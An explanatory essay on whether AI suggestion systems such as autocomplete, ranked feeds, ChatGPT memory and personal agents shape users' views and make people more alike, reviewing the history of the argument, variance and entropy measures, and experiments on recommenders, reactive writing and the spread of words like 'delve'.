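# How repeated AI suggestions may shape users' thoughts and make people more alike

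## What the claim says and where it came from

Suggestion systems are programs that propose what a person might write, read, buy, believe or do next. They include autocomplete, ranked social media feeds, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and personal agents that carry out tasks for people. Since the mid-1990s, critics have argued that people absorb such programs' suggestions, come to regard them as their own thinking, and end up matching the software's model of them and resembling one another.

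One example illustrates the whole argument. Suppose a woman is writing to a colleague about a plan to close the high street to cars, and she has no firm view on it. She types "My worry is", and her mail program suggests "the effect on small shops". She accepts the suggestion. When the colleague disagrees, she defends the point, finding reasons for it as she goes. The program's assistant then saves a note that she cares about small shops. A week later, it offers her an article on failing high streets. When she writes to the council, it suggests an opening sentence on the same theme, which she also accepts.

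Anyone who thinks this story is typical, and that it matters, has to hold six things:

1. People adopt suggestions: the proposed words or choices enter what they write, say or do (uptake).
2. Adopted suggestions change what people believe or want, and the change lasts and feels like their own (internalisation).
3. Repetition makes the change accumulate.
4. Because the suggestions come from a user model, meaning the system's internal estimate of what this person wants or will do, the person comes to fit the model (convergence on the model).
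5. People who use the same systems grow alike (convergence between people).
6. This is a loss.

Some of the premises could be true while others are false. The woman could accept the sentence about shops and soon forget it, which would make the first premise true of her and the second false. People could also write more alike without believing anything new, so the fifth can be true without the second. The sixth is a value judgement, which experiments alone can't settle. The fourth and fifth are also in some tension, since there seems to be no reason why a system that fitted each person perfectly would make them all the same.

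### How a suggestion reaches a person

Autocomplete uses a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the text so far. The keyboard or mail program shows a likely continuation, and the writer accepts it or keeps typing. Google's Smart Compose, added to Gmail in 2018, works this way. *In Other Words* (Chokshi, 2021) describes how "to tab" became shorthand for accepting its predictions with the Tab key. Google said that Smart Compose had memorised only phrases common to many users. Apple's QuickType, a phone feature from 2014, was more personal. It drew on the owner's past conversations and adjusted its suggestions to the recipient, on the theory that people write more casually to a spouse than to a boss.

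A ranked feed suggests things to read. X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its feed, and ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains its two stages. The software first turns the user and each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and compares them by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high total means that the post probably suits the user. A second model then uses the user's history to predict what the user would do with each remaining post. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists fifteen predicted actions, including replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The list doesn't include what the user believes or would want to read on reflection, though a click might hint at either.

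Since 2024, ChatGPT has answered questions partly from what it remembers about the user. Thurrott, a technology news site, reports that in April 2024 users could ask it to remember particular facts, a year later it could draw on all their past chats, and in 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a summary of each user that updates itself in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can include files and connected email, and remembered details can shape a web search before the user sees any results. For example, someone who once mentioned a diet may get a different list of restaurants without asking for the list to be changed.

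A personal agent can also act for its user. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, illustrates the difference with an email. A chatbot helps to draft the reply, while an agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the answer. In practice, the user usually has to approve the action first. In *Introducing Muse*, Meta promises that the agent will ask before it sends an email or buys anything. Meta also promises "unprompted" suggestions, such as a menu for a dinner party or a grocery list made from a recipe video that the person saved on Instagram. These suggestions arrive as finished work that the user only has to accept.

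### What a user model contains

ChatGPT's saved memories are plain sentences, so they are much easier to study than a feed's user model, which is largely a row of numbers that nobody can read. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The memories came from the chat histories of 80 volunteers in the United States and Europe who had used their legal right to obtain their own data.

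ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The true figure may be a little lower, because the researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" or "save" and would have missed any phrased differently. About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information. Among these, desires were by far the most common kind, at 73%, ahead of intentions, emotions and beliefs. One entry recorded a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. Such entries give the model the kind of information the fourth premise requires, since they record a person's goals as well as her name and job.

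Most of the entries accurately recorded the conversations. The researchers had another language model compare them with each user's full history, and it judged that 77% restated or paraphrased what the user had said. In one of the errors, a participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The inference is reasonable and may well be true, but the participant might have been choosing music for a friend's party. ChatGPT had recorded a single request as a lasting preference, which could then shape later answers.

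Users can inspect and correct some of this. OpenAI lets them edit the summary or turn memory off. It also warns that the summary leaves things out and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

### How widely people use these systems

OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (reported by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). In February it had 900 million weekly users.

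Personal agents are newer and smaller. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for most uses. OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks, which is close to the fourth premise's starting point.

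However, a system can reach many people and still contribute very little to what each of them writes. Google once said that Smart Compose saved its users two billion characters of typing a week. Chokshi divided this by Gmail's roughly 1.5 billion users and got less than two characters each. Her calculation assumes that everyone had the feature switched on, so people who actually used it saved more on average. Agents that draft whole replies could contribute much more per person, but to far fewer people.

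### Where the idea came from

The earliest full statement of the claim is Jaron Lanier's 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*. Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, was attacking a fashionable prediction that "intelligent agents" would get to know people and filter the coming flood of online information for them. Hardly any such agents existed at the time, and his examples were Microsoft's Bob, a cartoonish home assistant, and Apple's Newton, a handheld computer.

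Lanier thought that an agent's model of its user's interests would be "a cartoon model", and that the user would then see a cartoon version of the world through it. For example, an agent files a taste for Balinese ritual under travel and then suggests a travel game show, confirming its own model. He also thought personal software could make people alike because agents, as small programs, have more in common with each other than people do. If agents sort everyone's interests into the same few categories, people end up looking more similar than they did before.

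Lanier was angrier about the effect on the person, which he described in five steps. First, a person defers to the program because it has a reputation for being smart. Second, she starts to think of it as being like a person. Third, by what Lanier called "unavoidable psychological algebra", she starts to think of herself as being like the computer. Fourth, she limits herself to the categories the software contains, without noticing what she has lost. The fifth step, which makes this much worse, happens if the software is an agent. An agent contains a model of her, and she unconsciously keeps to behaviour that fits it.

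The third step is the weakest. Lanier gave no evidence for the algebra, and people who talk to their cars don't come to think of themselves as cars. But his conclusion doesn't depend on this step. *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece he wrote for *Wired*, proposed a simpler mechanism: agents would offer a path of least resistance, and people would gradually adjust their lives to it, perhaps without knowing. He compared this to the way people already arrange their finances to improve the credit ratings that databases calculate. The comparison shows that people adapt to a model when they benefit, but not that they internalise it, because someone who takes out a credit card to improve her score generally knows why she did it. The contortions of Newton owners, which he invited readers to observe, don't show internalisation either, because the owners could stop when they put the device down.

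Current systems can store memories as sentences, which give a much less cartoonish picture of a user than a handful of marketing categories, although the Nirvana entry shows that the old mistake still happens on a small scale. Lanier also said he would be satisfied if users could edit what the agent does, since they would then be using a tool and taking responsibility for it. ChatGPT's memory controls partly allow this, though it is unclear whether many people use them.

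Twenty years later, in 2014, the philosopher Evan Selinger applied the worry to predictive text. Shortly before QuickType's release, he told an interviewer in Big Think's *Why Your Devices Shouldn’t Do the Work of Being You* that "predicting you is predicting a predictable you". He argued that a suggestion is both a guess and a nudge, because overriding a good-enough phrase takes effort and accepting it takes almost none. The interviewer, David Berreby, asked what harm a good guess could do if the user would have written the same message anyway. Selinger replied that effort is how people show care for each other. That may be true of love letters, and it explains why even an accurate prediction might be bad for a relationship, but it leaves open whether predictions change the person.

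Selinger (2015), in *Will autocomplete make you too predictable?*, coined the phrase "personalised cliches". Software that learns a person's idiosyncrasies and repeats them back as suggestions turns them into boilerplate. It probably gives extra weight to whatever the person says most often, and it cannot detect when a favourite expression has gone stale.

This fear differs from Lanier's, though later writers tend to conflate the two. Lanier fears that people will become alike by limiting themselves to fit a model that is too crude. In Selinger's account the model is accurate, and people stop outgrowing it. Each person would become a caricature of herself but remain as different from her neighbours as before.

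The writer Nicholas Carr quoted Selinger in September 2014 and added the third premise. In *Speak, algorithm*, a post on his blog Rough Type, he imagined people choosing predicted replies over writing their own to save a little work, until writing their own began to feel like a lot of work. The software would then have fewer original replies to learn from and would be making "predictions based on earlier predictions".

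The best objection came from a reader called Marek in the comments. He said he composed his answer in his head before typing it, so a correct prediction cut his typing from 25 keystrokes to five without changing the answer. This is a serious point about short messages, and it shows that the disagreement is over whether the suggestion arrives before or after the thought. But it can't be right about all writing, since Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos later found in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* that image captions written with suggestions were shorter and more predictable. Marek also allowed one exception, for a system that proposed an answer with no input from the user, which Muse and Dots are built to do.

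*Re-Engineering Humanity* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2018) widened the argument to fitness trackers, social media and electronic contracts. Contracts are the most telling case, because websites make it so easy to click "I agree" that people learn not to read the terms. The book's thesis is that designing a programmable world goes together with producing predictable, programmable people. This is broader than the six premises, since an "I agree" button teaches everyone the same response without needing a model of the person clicking it.

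Chokshi places fears of this kind in a long series of moral panics, going back to warnings that the printing press endangered the health of female readers. Selinger himself conceded that early fears about texting's effect on language had proved unfounded. This record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't settle whether the current fear is justified, because the earlier technologies did not collect data on each person and use it to write their next sentence.

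### Persuasion, lost skill and addiction

The claim has three neighbours, and evidence for one of them often turns up as evidence for another.

In open persuasion, somebody wants the audience to reach a conclusion, and the audience knows it. Nobody wanted the woman in the opening example to defend small shops; the AI suggested the phrase only because it was likely. Selinger made the same point, saying there are "no bad actors" here, only small agendas that add up. A company could bias its suggestions on purpose, and Lanier expected advertisers to bribe or hack people's agents. That would make the problem worse, but the six premises don't require it.

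Loss of skill concerns what people can still do without the tool. Selinger denied that predictive text would make abilities atrophy, and in any case losing a skill and internalising a suggestion are tested differently. Asking the woman to write a letter without the software tests whether she has lost a skill, while asking her some weeks later what she thinks about the high street tests whether she has internalised a suggestion.

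Addiction means being unable to stop, which is different from having your opinions changed. Someone who scrolls for six hours a day against his own wishes may keep all his opinions, while someone who happily writes three emails a week with AI suggestions may adopt a new opinion while writing the second.

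## Two ways people can lose variety: within one person and between people

Lanier feared that software would make people alike, while Selinger feared that it would make each person a caricature of herself. A system can cause one of these changes without the other. Someone who used to read poetry, history and novels and now reads only crime fiction has lost variety in her own choices. If everyone on a street takes up the same six kinds of book, they have converged with one another, even though each of them may be reading more widely than before.

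### Splitting variety into two parts

Suppose that a scale from 0 to 10 runs from light comedy to bleak drama, and that every film a person watches has a place on it. The usual measure of variety on such a scale is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If everyone watches the same number of films, the variance of all their choices together splits exactly into two parts:

Total variance = variance between people's averages + average variance within a person

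If three people have average tastes of 2, 5 and 8, the group's mean is 5. Their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. Each person's taste also varies from night to night, with a variance of 4, so the total variance is 6 + 4 = 10.

A generic system, which gives everyone the same suggestions, might pull each person's average halfway to 5. The averages would then be 3.5, 5 and 6.5, and the variance between people would fall to 1.5. A personalised system might leave the averages unchanged but keep each person closer to their usual taste, halving each person's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from 2 to 1.

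| | Between people | Within a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Generic system | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Personalised system | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The generic system has made people more alike without narrowing any one person's range, while the personalised system has narrowed each person's range without making people more alike. Total variety falls in both cases, but more under the generic system, so someone who saw only the totals would mistake these for the same effect at different strengths.

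The total can also stay the same while both parts change. Ecologists use this split to study what animals eat, and *Ecological release from interspecific competition leads to decoupled changes* (Bolnick, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) reports such a case among sticklebacks in a Canadian lake. In enclosures without sculpin, a competing fish, each stickleback ate a wider range of prey, but the sticklebacks' diets also became more alike. The two changes cancelled out, so the population's overall variety stayed the same.

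### Shifting, fitting the model and splitting into camps

Three other changes are often mistaken for a loss of variety. The simplest is a mean shift, in which a group's average moves. If all three film-watchers move up by one point, to 3, 6 and 9, both parts of the variance stay the same. So an experiment can show that an AI system moved people's average opinion without showing that it made them more alike.

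Convergence on the model means that the gap between a person and the system's estimate of her shrinks because she has changed, rather than because the system has corrected its estimate. Suppose the system exaggerates the differences between the three people and puts them at 1, 5 and 9. If they come to match those estimates, the variance between them rises from 6 to about 10.7. If the system puts them at 4, 5 and 6 and they come to match, the variance drops to about 0.7. This partly resolves the tension between the fourth and fifth premises. Fitting their models makes people more alike only if the models are more alike than the people were, which is what Lanier expected of his cartoonish agents.

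Polarisation is harder to define because the word has so many meanings. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine in *Understanding Polarization*, and show that for any two of them, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. Suppose four people with opinions at 2, 4, 6 and 8 move to 3, 3, 7 and 7. The distance between the extremes has shrunk from 6 to 4, so polarisation has fallen in the sense of "spread". But the four now form two camps with no disagreement inside either, so it has risen in the sense of "group consensus". The variance between people has dropped from 5 to 4, so by that measure they have converged, though few people would describe a split into two unanimous camps as convergence.

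### Why choosing the likeliest option narrows

Variance works for tastes measured on a scale. For choices among categories, such as film genres, researchers often use entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next choice. Suppose a man picks drama 50% of the time, comedy 30% and horror 20%. His entropy in bits is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the minus sign dropped, which gives 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49. The maximum for three genres is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely.

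If an agent always chooses the genre he most probably wants, it picks drama every night, and the entropy falls to zero. This happens even though the agent is right about his tastes and each pick is the best available guess.

An agent that always picks drama matches his own choice 50% of the time. An agent that picks at random in his usual proportions of 50%, 30% and 20% matches it only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). So a company that grades its agents on how often they guess correctly will prefer the one that removes all the variety.

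The effect on differences between people depends on whether the agent picks each person's likeliest option or the most popular option overall. If three people have different favourite genres and the agent gives each only her favourite, they will look more different than they are. If it goes by what is most popular overall, they will all get the same thing. In an informal test that Salon (2025) published, someone posing as 100 different customers asked ChatGPT to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream flavour. ChatGPT named one of the two most popular flavours 96 times.

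In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, computational social scientist Sandra Matz says AI could have this effect because language models predict the most likely next word or event, and "by definition, that's average". This is slightly wrong, because the most likely choice can differ from the average. If someone loves slapstick and tragedy, his most likely choice is one of the two, while the average is a wistful comedy-drama that he might hate. Language models also usually add some randomness when they choose words, so they don't always produce the most likely answer. Matz's argument shows which way an agent will tend to err, but we need experiments to measure the size of the effect.

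### Two recommenders with opposite effects

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, each had a shelf of ten podcasts to try. For some, a neural network chose the ten, based mainly on their music history. The others got the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country.

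Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of their listening across podcast categories was 11.51% lower with the personalised shelf, while the differences between listeners grew by 5.96%. Each person's listening was less varied, as with the personalised system in the film example, but here people also became more different from one another.

The 11.51% drop isn't a clean causal effect, because the personalised shelf attracted more people to podcasts, and a newcomer who plays one episode has little variety to measure. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a drop of about the same size. The increase in differences between listeners is harder to interpret. Someone who plays a single news podcast in two weeks counts as all news, however broad her interests are, so narrow listening over a short period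 almost automatically makes people look different from each other.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found nearly the opposite in an experiment with 1,138,238 users at a large North American retailer. The recommender told shoppers what other buyers of an item also bought. Sales were more concentrated on popular products with recommendations than without them. Yet individuals could buy a wider variety, because the recommender led them to new kinds of product, and led similar shoppers to the same ones. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had already shown in a model that this could happen. For example, if four people who each bought a different product all switch to buying the same two, each buys twice as many different products as before, but all four now buy the same things.

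These results don't contradict each other. Holtz and colleagues compared personalised suggestions with popular ones on Spotify, and measured the mix of categories each person played. Lee and Hosanagar compared a retailer's recommender with no recommender, and measured how evenly sales were spread across products. Whether recommendation algorithms reduce variety therefore depends on what they are compared with and how variety is measured.

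### Agents that choose for people

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of both kinds of loss with language models in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*. They studied how the variety of a person's choices changes when an agent makes those choices.

Their first study used Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed, with 110 pages per person and 110,000 choices in all. For each person, the researchers drew 100 of these pages at random, arranged them in 50 pairs and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the person. A personalised agent received her age, her gender, the other ten pages and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from her status updates. The human baseline was a random pick from each pair. Because the person had followed both pages, a random pick gives a fair sample of her tastes. For the same reason,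 the agents could not introduce anything new, only favour some of her existing tastes over others.

In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which listed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. They made 12,097 choices in total. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items on each person's behalf, either with no information about the person or with a 20-line profile based on their ChatGPT history.

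Matz and colleagues measured three things. Distinctiveness is how unpopular the chosen items are. In the Facebook data, Eminem had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf had 69, so following Piaf is more distinctive. Topical diversity is the entropy of the choices across categories. Psychological diversity, in the first study, is how much the typical follower's personality varies from page to page. In the second study, it is how much the items' plot summaries or descriptions differ, which makes it another measure of subject matter.

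The table gives the difference between each agent's choices and the human baseline, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Generic, Study 1 | Personalised, Study 1 | Generic, Study 2 | Personalised, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

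The generic agent chose more popular things than people did in both studies, and the effect was very large in the second. The personalised agent slightly reduced psychological diversity in both. Its largest reduction in the first study was in topical diversity, but in the second study that difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agents did not reduce variety on every measure. The generic agent's choices were more psychologically diverse than people's own in both studies, and the personalised agent's choices were considerably more distinctive than people's own in the second.

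This last result probably reflects how people choose as much as how agents do. The participants' own picks were much more popular than a random selection from the catalogue, which left plenty of room for an agent to be less conventional than they were.

The way an agent chose items also mattered a great deal. When the generic agent picked one item at a time instead of a whole list, its gain of 0.29 in topical diversity became a loss of 0.80. This is probably because a model asked for twelve films at once tends to balance the list, but has no list to balance when asked for one film at a time. Diversity fell most with an agent that saw the person's own picks, chose one item at a time and added each choice to the record before making the next. That agent's topical diversity was 1.58 standard deviations below people's own. The comparison is a little unfair, because this agent had to choose from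 items the person had passed over. But it shows how an agent's choices can narrow further with each step when it treats them as evidence of what the person likes, even though the person hasn't changed.

Most of the personalised agents also failed to preserve which people were more adventurous than others. Someone with unusual tastes was generally no more likely than anyone else to get unusual picks. The exception was agents that had seen the person's own choices in the same domain, especially when those agents chose the whole list at once.

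None of this shows that people change. Nobody in the first study relied on an AI agent, although Columbia Business School wrote in its summary that people who rely on agents end up choosing more like everyone else. The Facebook data came from an app that ran from 2007 to 2012, and the researchers worked out afterwards what an agent would have picked. In the second study, nobody had to watch the films chosen for them. If people did follow such choices, what they watched would narrow straight away, but their tastes might not.

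Matz and colleagues also did not measure the variance between people. An agent that recommended the same obscure film to everyone would score high on distinctiveness while making its users more alike.

The researchers came closest to testing suggestions that people could refuse when they varied the order of items in the catalogues. Some participants saw a random order, some saw one that ChatGPT had generated to appeal to a general audience, and some saw one that it had tailored to them. The order made no detectable difference to the diversity of their choices, and only a small one to distinctiveness. This is good evidence that people don't just take whatever comes first when they have time to browse and a list to fill. It is weaker evidence about feeds or autocomplete, where looking past the first suggestion takes effort and most people are in a hurry.

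### Measuring similarity in writing

Variety is harder to measure in writing than in film choices, because writing has no obvious scale or set of categories. Counting shared words and phrases detects copying, but misses cases where two people make the same point in different words. Many researchers therefore use embeddings, the long lists of numbers that X's feed uses to match posts to readers. A program turns each text into an embedding, and the researcher calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The average over all pairs measures how alike the texts are.

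An embedding designed to capture meaning can miss changes in style. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found in more than 880,000 texts that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. A researcher who compared only meanings could have found no effect. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) define homogenisation as a loss of diversity in meanings, so emails with the same cheerful tone but different contents wouldn't count.

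Embeddings can also fail to separate a topic from an opinion about it. A letter in favour of closing the high street to cars and a letter against it share most of their subject matter, so their embeddings may be close together. And because an average over all pairs is a single number, it can be the same whether people's views are spread out or clustered in two tight groups.

Studies also need several texts from each participant to separate differences between writers from each writer's day-to-day variation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does the equivalent for AI-simulated survey respondents by asking each one the same question three times and calculating what share of the variance lies between respondents. In the film example, that share is 60% with no system, 27% with the generic one and 86% with the personalised one, and none of these figures could be calculated from one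 film per person.

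## How people take over an AI system's words and topics

When two people discuss the same thing for a while, they usually settle on the same words for it. Psychologists call this entrainment and were studying it long before chatbots existed. It is relevant to the first premise, uptake, because it shows that people adopt their conversation partner's wording without being asked to.

### Settling on a name for a shoe

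In a 1996 experiment, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark had one person describe picture cards so that a partner could find the matching ones. According to *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, 77% of speakers said "shoe" when the set contained only one shoe. When the next set contained several, 95% used a more exact name, such as "loafer". The pairs then returned to the first set, where "shoe" would have been enough, but 52% of speakers still said "loafer". Speakers were more likely to keep the exact name if they had used it often.

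People often give more detail than a listener needs, so some of the 52% may just have been wordy. But most of them had used only "shoe" the first time.

People copy grammar in the same way. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in which researchers telephoned Dutch shopkeepers. Shopkeepers who were asked "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those asked "What time does your shop close?" tended to answer "Five o'clock".

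The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod built a general theory on such findings in 2004. Hearing a word or a grammatical construction activates it in memory, and the activation fades slowly, so the listener is more likely to use the same form next. In their account, matching at one level also encourages matching at others, so people who share words and grammar come to picture the situation in the same way. Garrod had earlier watched pairs of players describe their positions in a maze, and the players took over a way of seeing the maze along with the words. If one said "I'm two along, four up", the other tended to answer in the same style, and if one said "I'm at B4", the other might reply "I'm at A5".

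### Why people copy computers

Memory is only one possible explanation. People may also repeat a word because they know their partner understands it. For example, native English speakers adopted a foreigner's phrase "the chair that can go back and forth" when the foreigner seemed not to know "rocking chair". People may also repeat a partner's words to be friendly, since people tend to like those who mimic them.

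Computers help separate these explanations, because few people need to be polite to a computer. Brennan found that people often adopt a computer system's terms, partly for the same reasons they adopt a human partner's and partly for different ones. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues ran five experiments. They told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but a script produced all the responses. Both groups tended to repeat the partner's words. In their 2010 review, Branigan and colleagues concluded that people generally match their language more to a computer's than to another person's, mainly because they want the computer to understand them.

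If people reuse a computer's words because they doubt it knows others, they might do so less as computers improve. Someone who doubts that a machine knows the word "couch" has a good reason to repeat the machine's word, "sofa", but nobody has that reason with ChatGPT.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, later expanded), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested whether people adopt a modern chatbot's words. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI partner. The researchers had secretly told the AI to use one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each participant. When participants described pictures aloud during the game, they used the AI's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described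 new pictures for a future human player, with no chatbot present. They still used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Memory explains the last result well. Politeness or a wish to be understood by the chatbot can't easily explain it, because the chatbot had gone and the descriptions were for a human. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary, which also fits an automatic process better than a deliberate one. Still, a participant might have taken "mug" to be the proper term in this game. Three minutes is also a short time, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone was still saying "mug" the next day.

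### Writing with suggestions on the screen

Unlike a conversation partner, who speaks in turn, autocomplete puts words in the middle of the writer's own sentence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects writing. They asked 19 people to write a short opinion piece about the effect of social media on society, using an editor that offered a continuation whenever they paused for about two seconds. Immediately afterwards, each writer watched a replay, which an interviewer stopped at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

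The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The researchers set it up to give some writers text praising social media and others text criticising it.

Most writers began by recalling something of their own, such as a friend they had made online. When they paused to think, a suggestion appeared. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Suggestions often arrived before the writer had finished the thought. One writer was still trying to frame a sentence when the software supplied one. Marek objected to Carr's blog post that a correct suggestion merely saves typing, but this is true only if the writer has already finished the thought.

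The writers then decided whether to keep the suggestion, usually by asking only whether they agreed with it. One writer who had planned to focus on the benefits of social media accepted sentences about its harms because they "weren't wrong". Many also admired the prose, and one took its quality as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. That writer read the first few suggestions in full, then began pressing Tab to accept them without reading to the end.

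Finally, the writers edited the text they had accepted to make it their own. They replaced "however" with "but", shortened sentences and added examples from their own lives. One kept the assistant's claim that "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall", unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms.

Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". The writer first asks "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think?" But one trained writer, very irritated by the suggestions, typed fast enough to stop them from appearing.

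The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One denied any influence because they had turned some suggestions down. The writers did have final say over every sentence, but they could only judge the ideas the assistant showed them, and they didn't choose those ideas.

### Counting the topics

Bhat and colleagues' nineteen interviews can show how reactive writing works but not how much difference it makes, so they also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. In that experiment, 462 people wrote without AI, 423 wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, and 406 wrote with one that opposed it.

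People with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner. Reading suggestions probably used up much of the time they saved on typing. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, while a simulation indicated that this would have been only 72 seconds if they had paused as the control group did.

The researchers then used a language model to sort the essays and the suggestions into 20 topics. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and writers with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. For example, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' essay text.

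Part of this is simple copying. To look beyond it, Bhat and colleagues also counted only the words that people had typed themselves:

| | Whole essay | Self-typed text only |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of covering a topic after at least one suggestion on it, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, multiplying its odds by 3.97 would raise that share to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29%.

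These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it was continuing what people had already written. Someone who starts a sentence about lonely teenagers will get suggestions about loneliness, and would have written about loneliness anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work isn't strictly causal. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because the writers didn't choose their assistant's stance. It shows that the suggestions changed what people wrote about, though this includes text they copied from the assistant. The evidence that suggestions also changed what people typed for themselves is weaker. It comes partly from the interviews, in which several writers described this effect. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the assistant.

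The assistant was also an extreme case because its suggestions opposed social media, unlike those of Gmail's autocomplete. A tool with less slanted suggestions might shift topics much less. On the other hand, GPT-3 is now a very old model, and writers who were impressed by its sentences might accept even more from a current one.

### Chatbot words in speech

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly counted words that chatbots use especially often, the most famous being "delve". These words became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ChatGPT may have written or polished much of the text behind that increase, so it is weak evidence of a change in scientists' own vocabulary.

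Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have taken up an AI system's words, because they can't paste AI text into a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But speakers often write their talks in advance, and some may have used ChatGPT to help.

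Yakura and colleagues looked for unscripted speech in podcasts. They kept those in which speakers talked with each other, and trained a program to recognise spontaneous talk from hesitations and corrections. The program agreed with human judges about 90% of the time. The filtering left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio.

Researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighting them so that their combined popularity closely matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The combination's popularity after the release served as the forecast for "delve". In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the forecast between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts,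 it was slightly below the forecast.

| Type of podcast | "Delve", 13–18 months after release | "Delve", after its later decline |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All categories sampled together | +9% | −35% |

Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than before.

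ChatGPT might have picked up words that were already becoming more common. Yakura and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with false, earlier release dates. For the 28 false dates whose following 18 months ended before the real release, the words typical of ChatGPT showed almost no acceleration. A long-running fashion is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Imitation of other people is much harder to rule out. A guest may say "delve" because the host just did, or because she has read it in articles, even if she has never used ChatGPT. The word would still have spread because of ChatGPT, but she would have got it from another person. Podcast transcripts don't show whether a speaker learned a word from the chatbot or from other people. The experiment with mugs and cups shows that people can pick up words directly from an AI system, but not how much of the rise this explains.

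After its rise, the use of "delve" in speech fell well below normal. By 2024 people were mocking the word in newspapers and on social media as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had begun to use it less. Hearing the word less often probably isn't the whole reason for the decline, because that should only have returned its use to normal, and other words that ChatGPT avoids have not become rarer in speech. Many speakers seem to have dropped "delve" on purpose once they knew where it came from, which suggests that people can undo this kind of influence when they notice it.

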